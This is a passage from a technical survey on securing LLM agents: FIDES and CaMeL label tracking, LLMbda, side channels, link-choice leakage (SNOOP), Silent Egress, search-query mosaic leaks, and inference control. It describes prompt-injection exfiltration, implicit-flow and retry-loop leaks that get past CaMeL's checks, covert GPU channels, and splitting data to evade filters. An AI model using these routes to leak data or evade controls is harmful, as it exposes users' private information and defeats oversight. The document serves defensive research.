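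Sometimes the planner needs to know something about the hidden data before it can continue. It can open a variable, but the contents then enter the context and their label restricts what the planner may do afterward. As a compromise, FIDES can have the quarantined model answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, or one item from a short list. A yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. A policy may therefore let the planner read the answer and still act, though an attacker can cause that answer to be wrong.

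The label check before a tool call has two basic rules. A consequential call may proceed only if the planner's decision and all the arguments are trusted. A call may send data only if every recipient is entitled to read it. For the tests, Costa and colleagues loosened the first rule, on integrity, to ignore the arguments' labels. A payment could then go through with an account number from a stranger's invoice, as long as the planner had decided to pay before reading anything untrusted. This is the same problem as with Bob's address, and FIDES can prevent it with a rule that certain arguments, such as the recipient, must be trusted.

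Even with strict rules, FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers data that passes directly into a tool call, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference impractical because, after reading a secret, the agent could hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects.

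### What the tests of FIDES show

Costa and colleagues compared three planners on AgentDojo. The basic planner reads everything. The variable-only planner hides untrusted data and cannot read it. FIDES adds the quarantined model and the ability to open variables. The table shows the number of successful attacks with GPT-4o, after the researchers reviewed AgentDojo's verdicts by hand, and the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

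| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic | Yes | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Variable-only | No | 0 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 57.4 | 38.1 |
| Variable-only | Yes | 0 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

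With policy checks, FIDES stopped every attack, and so did the basic planner, which hides nothing. Without the checks, FIDES let through 21 attacks, about as many as the 20 that the simple tool filter allowed. The FIDES planner could open a variable, read the hostile text and carry on with all its tools. Costa and colleagues state that every planner allowed practical attacks when the checks were off. This is true by AgentDojo's count, which recorded 12 against the variable-only planner, but the manual review reduced those 12 to none. Hiding data can therefore stop these attacks without checks, provided the planner can never read the hidden data.

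In FIDES, the checks provide the security, and hiding data mainly lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block. With GPT-4o, the basic planner completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four workplaces without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES with checks completed 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the figures were 84%, 44% and 61%. FIDES with checks therefore completed fewer tasks than the unprotected planner, by 34 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1.

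The zero in the table needs qualifying. The manual review excluded attacks that only changed the agent's text, such as one that made it recommend a particular hotel, because FIDES does not try to stop them. The researchers labeled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where hostile text could appear, whereas a company would have to work this out for its own data. The design also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, which leaves out the attacks that Sakib and colleagues found so effective against some models. The planner in these tests hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was secret, so the results show how well hiding data protects against hostile text, and the policy checks alone had to keep secrets from leaving.

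More recent tests show how much depends on the policy. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left out AgentDojo because current frontier models resist its standard attacks even without a defense. It tested three newer models on two other benchmarks, using two versions of FIDES built with Microsoft's agent software. The first had labels and checks, and the second added automatic hiding and a quarantined model. On AgentThreatBench, with a prompt that encouraged the models to follow instructions they found in data, attacks succeeded in 25% to 31% of runs with the first version and 5% to 25% with the second. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 long office tasks, hiding made little difference, and attacks succeeded in roughly 26% to 35% of runs with either version.

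Kravchenko and colleagues compared FIDES with their own system. The FIDES policies they wrote left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as one on the exact recipient of a message, so the comparison does not fairly measure the best FIDES can do. It does show that an agent with labels, hidden variables and a quarantined model remains open to any attack its policy permits.

### Tasks that depend on the hidden data

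Costa and colleagues explain much of the lost work by dividing tasks according to whether the agent's actions depend on what it reads. A task is data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a final response, solves it whatever the data contains. If ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) is the set of sequences that solve task *t* when the data is *d*, and *D* is the set of all possible data, then the task is data-independent when

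⋂ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over every *d* in *D*

Sending a colleague the three latest emails is data-independent, because the planner can pass them along in variables. Sending a summary of them is also data-independent, although a quarantined model has to write the summary. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails proposes a meeting is data-dependent, because the planner needs information from the emails before it can choose its next step.

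The next table shows the percentage of AgentDojo's user tasks in each group, followed by the percentage that FIDES completed with o1 and policy checks.

| Workplace | Independent, no reading needed | Independent, with a quarantined model | Data-dependent | Completed by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5 | 47.5 | 5.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 0.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 18.7 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 56.2 |
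| Slack | 19.0 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 54.3 |

Ideally, FIDES would complete all the data-independent tasks. These make up 56.2% of the total in banking and 57.1% in Slack, almost exactly what it achieved with o1, so a better model would gain little there unless the policy changed. In the other two workplaces, FIDES had plenty of room to improve. Costa and colleagues found that when GPT-4o failed, it sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. Such mistakes should become rarer as models improve.

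Hiding data from a model can also make its decisions worse in ways that a security test does not record, because the model may guess. Every travel task requires reading the data, yet the variable-only planner with GPT-4o completed 44% of them with checks on, compared with 4% for o1. With GPT-4o, the planner sometimes picked the right hotel without having seen any ratings. In a banking task, the user wanted a new password if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions. The planner decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without opening the descriptions. The agent broke no rule, and AgentDojo counted the task as a success, but the agent had acted on incomplete evidence.

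The fixed-form answers in FIDES should make some data-dependent tasks possible. For example, the quarantined model could report whether an email proposes a meeting, and then extract the date and time into a variable. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested a similar approach. Their agent can open a temporary branch of the conversation, read untrusted data there and return only a value in an agreed format, such as a number within set limits. The harness then discards the branch, so the hostile text never enters the main context. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one of their models, the full system completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches. No attack succeeded in either case. As in FIDES, isolating the data mostly helped the agent finish its work. The branch can still return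 a false value in the agreed format, so someone has to decide whether the main agent may rely on it.

None of this is enough when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted document. Many AgentDojo banking tasks require this, including one in which the agent must make a payment specified in a file. FIDES blocks the payment once the planner has read the file. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can do such tasks because its planner may endorse chosen data, explicitly accepting it as fit to direct an action. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels could not separate the real request from the false one, because both would have come from the same untrusted file. Without endorsement, both the attack and the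 user's task failed.

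## How does hidden information get out through side channels?

FIDES and CaMeL label data and follow it as it passes from a document to a variable to a tool call. But information can also leave an agent without anyone copying the data. If an assistant sends a message only when the user's bank balance is high, the recipient learns something about the balance from the message's arrival, whatever it contains. This is a side channel, a route that carries information through something not meant to carry it, such as timing, errors or choices.

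### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from reading any other files, but it might still pass the data it receives to the program's owner, usually without leaving any sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A program is confined if it cannot leak data, even if it doesn't work properly.

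The service could write the data to a file its owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could also encode data in the bill, which the owner has to receive, or signal by opening and closing a file the owner's program is also trying to use. It could also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine could read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. That signal would be noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code would get the data through reliably as long as there was any effect on speed.

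He sorted these routes into three kinds, each of which has a counterpart in agents.

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | Counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A temporary file that the owner can read | A memory or file shared with another agent |
| Legitimate | The bill for the service | A search query, web request or email |
| Covert | The program's effect on the speed of the machine | The model's effect on a shared processor |

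*PolicySniff* (2026) describes a covert channel between an agent and an observer who share a graphics processor. The observer infers which policy the agent has cached by measuring the observer's own computations while the agent works. The agent makes no tool call, so a check on tool calls would not detect the leak.

Lampson's simplest solution, which he considered impractical, was to forbid the confined program from calling any other program. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking. The customer determines what the channel will carry, for example by computing the bill from published specifications, and the operating system makes the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or generating spurious disk activity. Because masking can use a lot of resources, he also suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting how much data the channel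 can carry.

Limiting leaks is often more realistic than preventing them entirely, because an agent has to communicate to be useful. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, observes that an agent can always reveal one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Metere therefore tries to measure each channel's capacity and reduce it until an attacker could no longer extract a password or a customer record at a useful rate.

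### Leaks in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL's designers anticipated some side channels. According to *PolicySniff*, they analyzed leaks through conditional requests, errors that change what a program does next, and a clock. Their interpreter has no clock, and its strict mode addresses the other two by tracking which data influenced each decision. In an example from Garby and colleagues, an injected instruction tries to make the program send an email if the account balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL blocks the email, even though its text doesn't include the balance, because the program read the balance to decide whether to send it.

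The leak that Garby and colleagues found is less direct. In simplified form, the program starts with a variable called *rich*, which is true and public. One branch sets *rich* to false, but it runs only if the balance is at or below the threshold. A later line sends an email if *rich* is true.

| Balance | Does the branch run? | Value of *rich* | What the recipient observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | No | True, still public | An email |
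| At or below the threshold | Yes | False | No email |

When the balance is above the threshold, the branch does not run, so CaMeL never changes the variable's label. The decision to send the email then appears to depend only on public data, so CaMeL allows it. This is an implicit flow, in which information passes through the path a program takes. A monitor that assigns labels as the program runs, as CaMeL does, cannot label an assignment that never happens. Garby and colleagues trace the example to work by Fenton in 1974.

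One such email reveals one bit, and most information-flow control systems tolerate a leak of about that size. A second leak in CaMeL has no such limit. When a program fails, CaMeL's harness tries again, using a loop of ordinary Python that runs outside the label-tracking interpreter. Whether the security policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop receives that result every time. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes on, but each new attempt starts without a label showing that a secret may have influenced it.

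An attacker who can steer the attempts can therefore ask a different yes-or-no question each time. If the attacker knows that a balance is a whole number of dollars below 1,048,576 (2²⁰), twenty attempts that each halve the remaining range are enough to find the exact figure.

Both leaks require a program with a particular structure. CaMeL's privileged model writes its programs without reading untrusted text, so an attacker would have difficulty producing such a program with a hostile email alone. The leaks matter more if the attacker can influence the program in another way, as when the user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions a file contains.

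Garby and colleagues conclude more generally that labels protect data only where the system tracks it. The same weakness can appear between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on individual tools. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants' details on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the details to an outside address. The first two agents kept this text away from the models that write their programs. But the coordinating agent then put the summary, with the instruction in it, into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words and sent the email.

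Such failures were rare in their wider tests, which extended AgentDojo to multi-agent systems. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. The rate fell to 0.0% when the agents also passed untrusted data to each other through a separate channel that preserved the data's labels.

### What the LLMbda theorem closes

LLMbda, the programming language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents, prevents the leak through *rich* with a stricter rule. A program may not change anything public inside a branch that depends on secret data. In one example, a program tells a model that x is false, then, only if a secret is true, tells it to set x to true, and finally asks for the value of x. If the secret is true, the interpreter stops the program at the second message, because the decision to add to the public conversation depends on the secret.

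The program would have finished if the secret had been false, so anyone who sees it stop can infer that the secret is true. The noninterference theorem for LLMbda is "termination-insensitive," which means it allows this leak but rules out any other effect of the secret on the program's public output.

So a single run can still leak up to one bit. An LLMbda program cannot catch this kind of failure and try again, so it cannot collect a whole secret as CaMeL's loop can. But a person or an outside program could collect more by restarting it repeatedly, so an operator would need to limit restarts.

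This rule causes a problem because agents often have to correct their own programs. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, corrects its program in a practice phase with artificial tool results and runs it on real data only once it works. The corrections cannot depend on a real secret because the agent has not yet read one from its tools.

The theorem covers the conversation and the final result of a run, but not how long the run took or how heavily it loaded a shared processor. It also treats tools and data sources as part of the program, and the guarantee depends on the tool developer labeling each source correctly and placing a check before each sensitive action.

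A second theorem shows that endorsement does not weaken the protection of secrets, whatever data the attacker supplies. If Randori endorses a file that it should not have trusted, an attacker might use the file to redirect a payment, but could not use the endorsement to get a secret past the labels.

The next table compares how many of AgentDojo's banking tasks the agents completed when there was no attack. All figures are percentages.

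| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0 | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 62.5 | 54.2 |
| CaMeL without policy rules | 66.7 | Not tested | 70.8 |
| CaMeL with policy rules | 37.5 | Not tested | 37.5 |

There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, and the margins of error range from about 19 to 27 percentage points. Randori and CaMeL without its rules are effectively tied. Part of Randori's advantage over CaMeL with its rules comes from endorsement. Randori implements only some of CaMeL's rules.

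The case that LLMbda prevents implicit flows depends on the proof, because the security results are weaker evidence about side channels. The only two successful attacks on Randori redirected payments and leaked no secret, but AgentDojo could not have detected a secret that leaked through a failed run.

### Requests that the user does not see

Implicit flows require a program with an unusual structure, but an agent can also leak information through ordinary actions it has permission to take. Users may not notice, because they often see only the final answer.

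In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) had an agent summarize a web page whose hidden description contained an instruction. The agent sent private data from its context to the attacker's server in a web request, then gave the user a normal summary. The attack succeeded in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on the final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Splitting the data across several requests also got it past simple filters that inspect one request at a time.

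The model was small and fairly old (Qwen2.5 7B), and the researchers put the secret directly into its context, so the success rate is a poor guide to current agents. But with any model, checking the answer can't find data that left in an earlier request. In these tests, limiting which domains the agent could contact worked considerably better than changing the prompt. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* that privacy tests should examine everything an outsider can observe, as well as where a system stores its data.

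### What an agent's choice of links reveals

A filter that reads every outgoing request may catch a password in a web address, but it would miss the attack described in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), because the requests contain no private data. The attacker runs a website and places a link to it on a page the agent visits. The site then offers the agent several links on different subjects, and the agent follows the one most relevant to its task.

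In their example, a user asks why flu can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The site first offers pages on clinical outcomes and biological mechanisms, and the agent chooses mechanisms. The site then offers immune response and pathogenesis, and the agent chooses immune response. The attacker now knows a good deal about what the user wants to find out from only two page requests.

A choice among *k* links reveals at most log₂ *k* bits. Liang and colleagues compared link choice with five other signals that a website can observe, in a test where the attacker tried to guess which of four subjects the agent was researching. The last column shows how often the attacker was right when the agent produced a signal.

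| What the website observes | Maximum information per signal, in bits | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four links the agent follows | 2 | 93.8% |
| Whether a request arrives | 1 | 89.6% |
| How many requests arrive | 2 | 73.5% |
| The order of three requests | 2.6 | 67.9% |
| How much of a file the agent downloads | 2 | 62.4% |
| When a request arrives | 2 | 58.6% |

With four links, each choice reveals up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Six choices reveal up to 6 × 2 = 12 bits, enough to distinguish 4⁶ = 4,096 paths. Six is realistic, since the full attack used an average of 6.5 rounds per question in one of the main tests.

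Errors reduce this in practice. If the attacker read each choice correctly with probability 0.938, independently of the others, all six would be correct about 68% of the time (0.938⁶). But after four levels of increasingly specific choices, the attacker was actually right 49% of the time, compared with the 77% that independent errors would give.

An agent's choice of articles reveals the sort of information that shapes a search, such as a medical worry, a financial problem or a plan to move abroad. It would not normally reveal a cryptographic key, because a key has no bearing on which article the agent reads. Twelve bits are also far too few for a key, which typically has 128 or more.

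The full attack, SNOOP, offers the agent broad subjects first, then narrower ones as it responds. If the agent leaves and returns, the attack resumes where it left off. A language model then reconstructs the user's question or profile from the agent's choices. Liang and colleagues tested SNOOP on four agents with three models each, using 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 378 turns of conversation from 26 user personas.

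The researchers scored the reconstructions with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the attacker's conclusions that are right) and recall (the share of the true items that the attacker finds). Near misses earned half credit. The average score was 0.89 for the concepts in the StackExchange questions and 0.80 for the facts in the users' profiles. When they replaced one agent's choices with random ones, its score for questions fell from 0.81 to 0.10, which confirms that the information came from the choices.

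These results assume the agent finds the attacker's link. The researchers planted it on 2,600 pages that agents had tended to open early in their searches, and a real attacker would probably control far fewer. The score for questions leaves out the 6% of runs in which the agent did not produce a usable series of choices.

None of the four existing defenses tested lowered either score by more than 0.03. The defenses were a method that marks outside text, a filter on what enters and leaves the tools, a check that each action serves the user's task, and FIDES, which lowered the scores from 0.89 to 0.87 and from 0.80 to 0.77. The requests served the user's task and contained nothing secret, so the defenses had little basis for blocking them.

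Full noninterference would close this channel, but an agent that had to open the same pages whatever the user asked could hardly do research.

### Hiding the choice among decoys

Liang and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles Lampson's masking. In Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval, the harness downloads every page a site links to, regardless of the user's question. The agent then chooses among the local copies, so the site cannot observe its choice. When the agent needs a page it does not have, the harness requests it along with randomly chosen others, in shuffled order.

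This reduced both scores to 0.39. Almost all of the reduction came from precision, which fell from 0.87 to 0.29 for questions, while recall fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. The attacker still recovers the user's real subjects but mixes them with many false ones.

The harness had to fetch 4.3 to 4.5 times as many pages, and the agent took about 1.3 times as long. The test used the original attack. An attacker who knew about the decoys might do better by watching many sessions and looking for subjects that recur.

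### What a series of searches reveals

Decoy pages do not hide an agent's search queries. A company's agent might read internal documents and search the web in the same task, and the search provider could learn a good deal by combining the queries. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at a company called Lee's Market. Its next query, on a different subject, includes the figure 15%. None of the queries states that traffic grew by 15%, but an observer who reads them together can infer it.

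The benchmark has 1,001 tasks, most of which combine private company documents with public web pages. Each task is a chain of questions in which some questions depend on earlier answers, so the agent has a reason to put private facts into its searches. A language model acts as the observer and receives all the agent's web queries in order, but not the documents or the agent's answers. A task counts as a leak if the observer recovers at least part of a private fact.

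Gurung and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways.

| Version of the model | Tasks fully solved | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve the tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training the model only on the task made the leaks worse, probably because the model learned to search more. It averaged 7.4 web queries per task, up from 3.8. A prompt warning the original model about leaks reduced them only to 25.5%, mainly by making it search less.

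The privacy training uses a second model to estimate the probability *P* that a set of queries leaks something. Each time the agent issues a new batch of queries *w*, the method calculates two costs. If *W* is the set of recent queries including the new batch, and *W* \ *w* is the same set without it, then:

direct cost = max(0, *P*(*w*) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, *P*(*W*) − max(*P*(*W* \ *w*), 0.5))

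The agent's reward falls by the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost. Suppose a new batch of queries has a probability of 0.4 on its own, the earlier queries have 0.3, and together they have 0.8. The direct cost is zero because the new batch looks harmless on its own. The mosaic cost is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent's reward falls by 0.3 because of the combination.

The resulting model made 5.1 web queries per task, more than the original, but worded them differently. The share of queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

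How much the privacy-trained model still leaks depends on how good the observer is. With Anthropic's Opus 4.7 as the observer on a sample of 100 tasks, the model leaked in 14.3% of them, compared with 7.3% with the observer used in training. The original model leaked in 52.0% with Opus observing, so the improvement was still large. The experiments covered only three companies and trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

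This kind of training makes revealing queries less common but doesn't limit how many there can be. A filter outside the model can prevent some of the remaining leaks. When Gurung and colleagues deleted every named entity from the privacy-trained model's queries before they reached the search engine, leaks fell to 1.1% of tasks, and the model still solved 52.6%.

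## Can the model infer what it was not shown?

An agent's behavior can reveal hidden facts to outsiders, and the model can also work out hidden facts from material it is allowed to read. It can do this even when every control works as designed and the harness never shows it those facts.

### Two totals and one salary

Suppose an agent is allowed to ask a payroll database for totals but not for individual salaries. It asks for the total for a team of five and gets $412,000. It then asks for the total for the four members other than Dana and gets $330,000. The agent can now work out that Dana earns $412,000 − $330,000 = $82,000, even though both queries were allowed and neither answer alone reveals Dana's salary.

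This is the inference problem in databases. *Inference Control*, a chapter of a security textbook, gives a real example from a university computer laboratory that had only one woman among its full professors. Two queries, one for the average salary of all professors and one for the average salary of the men, would have revealed hers.

An obvious remedy is to refuse any query that covers fewer than *t* people. With a minimum of three, both payroll queries still pass. The database can also refuse queries that cover nearly everyone, so that each query must include between *t* and *N* − *t* of the *N* people on record. But in the late 1970s Denning, Denning and Schwartz found that if *t* is less than a quarter of *N*, and the database sets no other limits, there is usually a way around both rules. To find the total for a small forbidden group *C*, choose a group *T* of about half the people and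 let *T*′ be everyone else. Then:

sum(*C*) = sum(*C* ∪ *T*) + sum(*C* ∪ *T*′) − sum(*T*) − sum(*T*′)

Each member of *C* appears in both of the first two sums but in only one of the last two, and everyone else cancels out. All four groups are a permitted size. To prevent this, the database has to compare each new query with all the earlier ones. *Inference Control* notes that this task is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

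The same trick works on agents that turn plain-language requests into database queries. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) describes a variant in which a user asks about students numbered 1 to 9, then about students numbered 1 to 10. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six such agents. In one example, a user asks for the total tax in all regions and then for the total without North, which has a single taxpayer. When the user issued the queries one by one, the attack succeeded in 8% to 44% of attempts on four open-source agents, 12% on Google's BigQuery agent and none on Databricks's. When the user stated only a goal and the agent planned the queries, the rates were 20% to 40% on the open-source agents, 12% on Google's and 4% on Databricks's. Each agent faced only 25 attempts of each kind. Some attacks could also exploit a database account with too much access, so the rates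 do not measure inference alone.

### What else a model can reason from

The payroll case needs only one database, but an agent may read a mailbox, a calendar and the web during a single task. Intelligence analysts speak of a mosaic effect when harmless pieces of information combine into something sensitive. *Inference Control* gives the example of a journalist in New Zealand who identified many of the country's signals intelligence officers from patterns in lists of military and diplomatic postings. Gurung and colleagues measured the effect for outsiders who read an agent's searches, whereas inside an agent the model itself combines the pieces.

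The model also has knowledge from its training, which the harness cannot withhold. English hospital records for research replace each patient's name with an encrypted identifier. *Inference Control* points out that a web search gives the two dates on which Tony Blair, a former prime minister, was treated for an irregular heartbeat at a London hospital. Those dates are enough to find his identifier, and with it the rest of his record. A model whose training text included the dates might make the connection without searching, so cutting off its web access would not necessarily help. An agent with web access can do more. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes work by Li in which agents linked anonymized interviews to specific people by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps.

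*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that language models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from ordinary writing that doesn't state them, according to *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2025). Deleting the income field from a user's profile may therefore do little to hide their income if the agent can still read their messages.

Gaps in data can be informative too. *Inference Control* describes a system that gave drug companies weekly prescription counts for doctors, with letters in place of names. In a sample of the data, Doctor B's counts were 25, 31, 9 and 29. A sales representative who knew which local doctor had gone skiing in the third week could identify Doctor B.

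Refusals can reveal the information they are supposed to protect. In *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov gives an example with three secret numbers and a program that refuses any answer that would reveal one of them. A user asks for the sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest number and gets a refusal. If the largest number were more than 5, the answer would not show which of the three it was, so the program would have given it. The refusal therefore means that none of the numbers is more than 5, and since they add up to 15, all three must be 5.

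The solution is to base each refusal only on the new query and the past queries and answers, without looking at the true answer to the new query. The user can then predict the refusal, so they learn nothing from it. But the program has to refuse whenever answering would be unsafe for any data consistent with the earlier answers, so in this example it would never reveal the largest of the three numbers. An agent can also learn from a refusal. If it gets "access denied" for one file and "not found" for another, it learns that the first file exists. A harness can avoid this by returning the same message for both, but this makes honest mistakes harder to diagnose.

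### Tools Orchestration Privacy Risk

Qiao and colleagues studied how often agents disclose such inferences during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They call the danger Tools Orchestration Privacy Risk. Let *I* be the user's request, *O* the set of tool results and *S* a conclusion the task does not require. A case has to meet three conditions:

- *S* is sensitive, for example a health condition or a plan to change jobs.
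- No single result supports *S*: (*I*, {*o*}) ⊬ *S* for every *o* in *O*.
- Some combination of results does: (*I*, *M*) ⊢ *S* for some *M* ⊆ *O* with at least two results.

Here ⊢ means that language models acting as judges considered *S* well supported, which is weaker than a logical proof.

They illustrate the risk with a hypothetical assistant preparing an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge in the user's bank statement and a matching lunch in the calendar. The contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes "non-compete validity." The assistant infers that the user may be looking for a job with the competitor. It includes this in the report to the user's manager, although the report did not need it.

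To measure the risk, Qiao and colleagues built TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 artificial test cases. For each case, they split a sensitive conclusion into two to five fragments and put each fragment in a separate tool result, alongside information the task requires. The model reads the request and the descriptions of six tools, chooses which to use, receives stored results and writes an answer. Language models judge whether the answer completes the task and whether it leaks the conclusion by stating or clearly implying it.

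With reasoning switched off, six models completed an average of 98.0% of the tasks and leaked the conclusion in 88.6%. Leak rates ranged from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The leak rate rose with the number of fragments, from 78.7% with two to 93.4% with five.

These rates measure how often a model discloses the conclusion, not whether it can draw it. In one case, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B received the same results and had to check whether two parts of a background review matched. GPT-5.4 confirmed the match and gave no further detail about the underlying events. Qwen3-32B added that a code in the record indicated custody and a court outcome. GPT-5.4 may have interpreted the code just as well.

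The models' written reasoning is better evidence of how often they draw the conclusion. Qiao and colleagues also ran four of the models (Qwen3-32B, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash) on all 1,000 cases with reasoning switched on.

The conclusion appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 2,855 of these 4,000 runs, only in the reasoning in 440, and only in the answer in 402. The models wrote it somewhere in 92.4% of runs and leaked it in their answers in 81.4%. They may also have drawn it in other runs without writing it down.

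The design of the benchmark contributes to these high rates. Every case contains a sensitive conclusion, so the results do not show how often such cases arise in practice. The standard instructions were also to complete the task, with no mention of privacy. Some of the conclusions are much less sensitive than the one in the expense report. In one case, the supposed secret is that a person's network trace contains addressing signals, and the model only has to look up a code in a legend to find it.

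Qiao and colleagues then tried to reduce the leaks with three privacy instructions, such as one to report only what the task needs. They also developed a training method, TOP-Align, and applied it to Qwen3-32B. The method first trains the model on 1,500 answers that complete the task without revealing the conclusion. It then uses 1,800 pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer a safe, useful answer to one that leaks, gives needless private detail or refuses unnecessarily. The table shows the instruction that reduced leaks the most in each setting. All figures are percentages.

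| Setting | Safeguard | Tasks completed | Conclusions leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, reasoning off | None | 97.8 | 89.4 |
| Four models, reasoning off | Best instruction | 98.7 | 86.7 |
| Four models, reasoning on | None | 97.9 | 81.4 |
| Four models, reasoning on | Best instruction | 94.2 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B on 500 separate cases, reasoning off | None | 98.8 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-32B on 500 separate cases, reasoning off | Best instruction | 97.8 | 74.0 |
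| Qwen3-32B on 500 separate cases, reasoning off | TOP-Align | 97.4 | 64.8 |

With reasoning off, instructions made little difference, and training reduced leaks about three times as much as the best instruction did. Instructions worked considerably better with reasoning on. Qiao and colleagues tested TOP-Align only with reasoning off, so it is unclear how much training would add when reasoning is on.

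 The 500 separate cases also came from the same construction process as the training material, which probably favors TOP-Align.

### Why permission for each item is not enough

Access control usually attaches a permission to each item, such as a calendar or a bank statement. Permitted items can together reveal a forbidden one, so the rules would have to cover combinations too. *Inference Control* gives the example of a database that lists each person's area of residence, year of birth and medical condition. Each attribute may be harmless alone, and birth year may be harmless when paired with either of the others, but residence and condition together are sensitive. Counting single attributes, there are only seven combinations of three attributes, but more than a million of 20.

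Even a complete list of forbidden combinations would leave out what the reader already knows. In 1977, Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet a natural version of this standard, because readers may have other information.

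In Dwork and Naor's example, a database gives the average height of women of different nationalities. Someone who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out Gross's height, even if it has no record of her. Other readers learn almost nothing about Gross from the same average.

Whether a fact is safe to show therefore depends on the reader's existing knowledge, and nobody can fully list a language model's knowledge. Tallam adds that an agent may find its sources during the task, so a designer may not know in advance which items it will combine. Tallam considers the problem unsolved in the general case.

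### What it costs to prevent an inference

Withholding more data works, but the losses grow quickly. *Inference Control* gives the example of a university that publishes average marks for 12 combinations of major and minor subjects. Only two students combined geology with chemistry, so each could use the average to work out the other's mark. The university has to remove that figure, but readers could reconstruct it from the remaining figures and the overall averages, so it has to remove three more. In a table with *m* attributes, protecting one figure generally means removing 2ᵐ − 1 others, or 15 when there are four attributes.

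An agent may also need the revealing data for its task. The assistant could prepare the expense report without seeing the search history, and withholding that history would make the job search less obvious. But the assistant needs the restaurant charge and the calendar entry, which show a lunch with a competitor's recruiter, and that lunch alone suggests a job search.

Labels can track some combinations. Under FIDES's rule, anything the model writes after reading the search history carries a label that excludes the manager, so the harness would block the expense report. It would also block a harmless report written from the same context. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) compared the main ways of protecting privacy in agents and found that only information-flow control covers both leaks from combined results and inference across sessions.

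But labels would not protect Dana's salary. An analyst who may read both totals may also read anything derived from them, including their difference. To prevent the subtraction, the system must record what each person has already received. *Inference Control* warns that these checks become more complex over time, often exponentially, and that users can evade them by pooling their answers or opening a second account.

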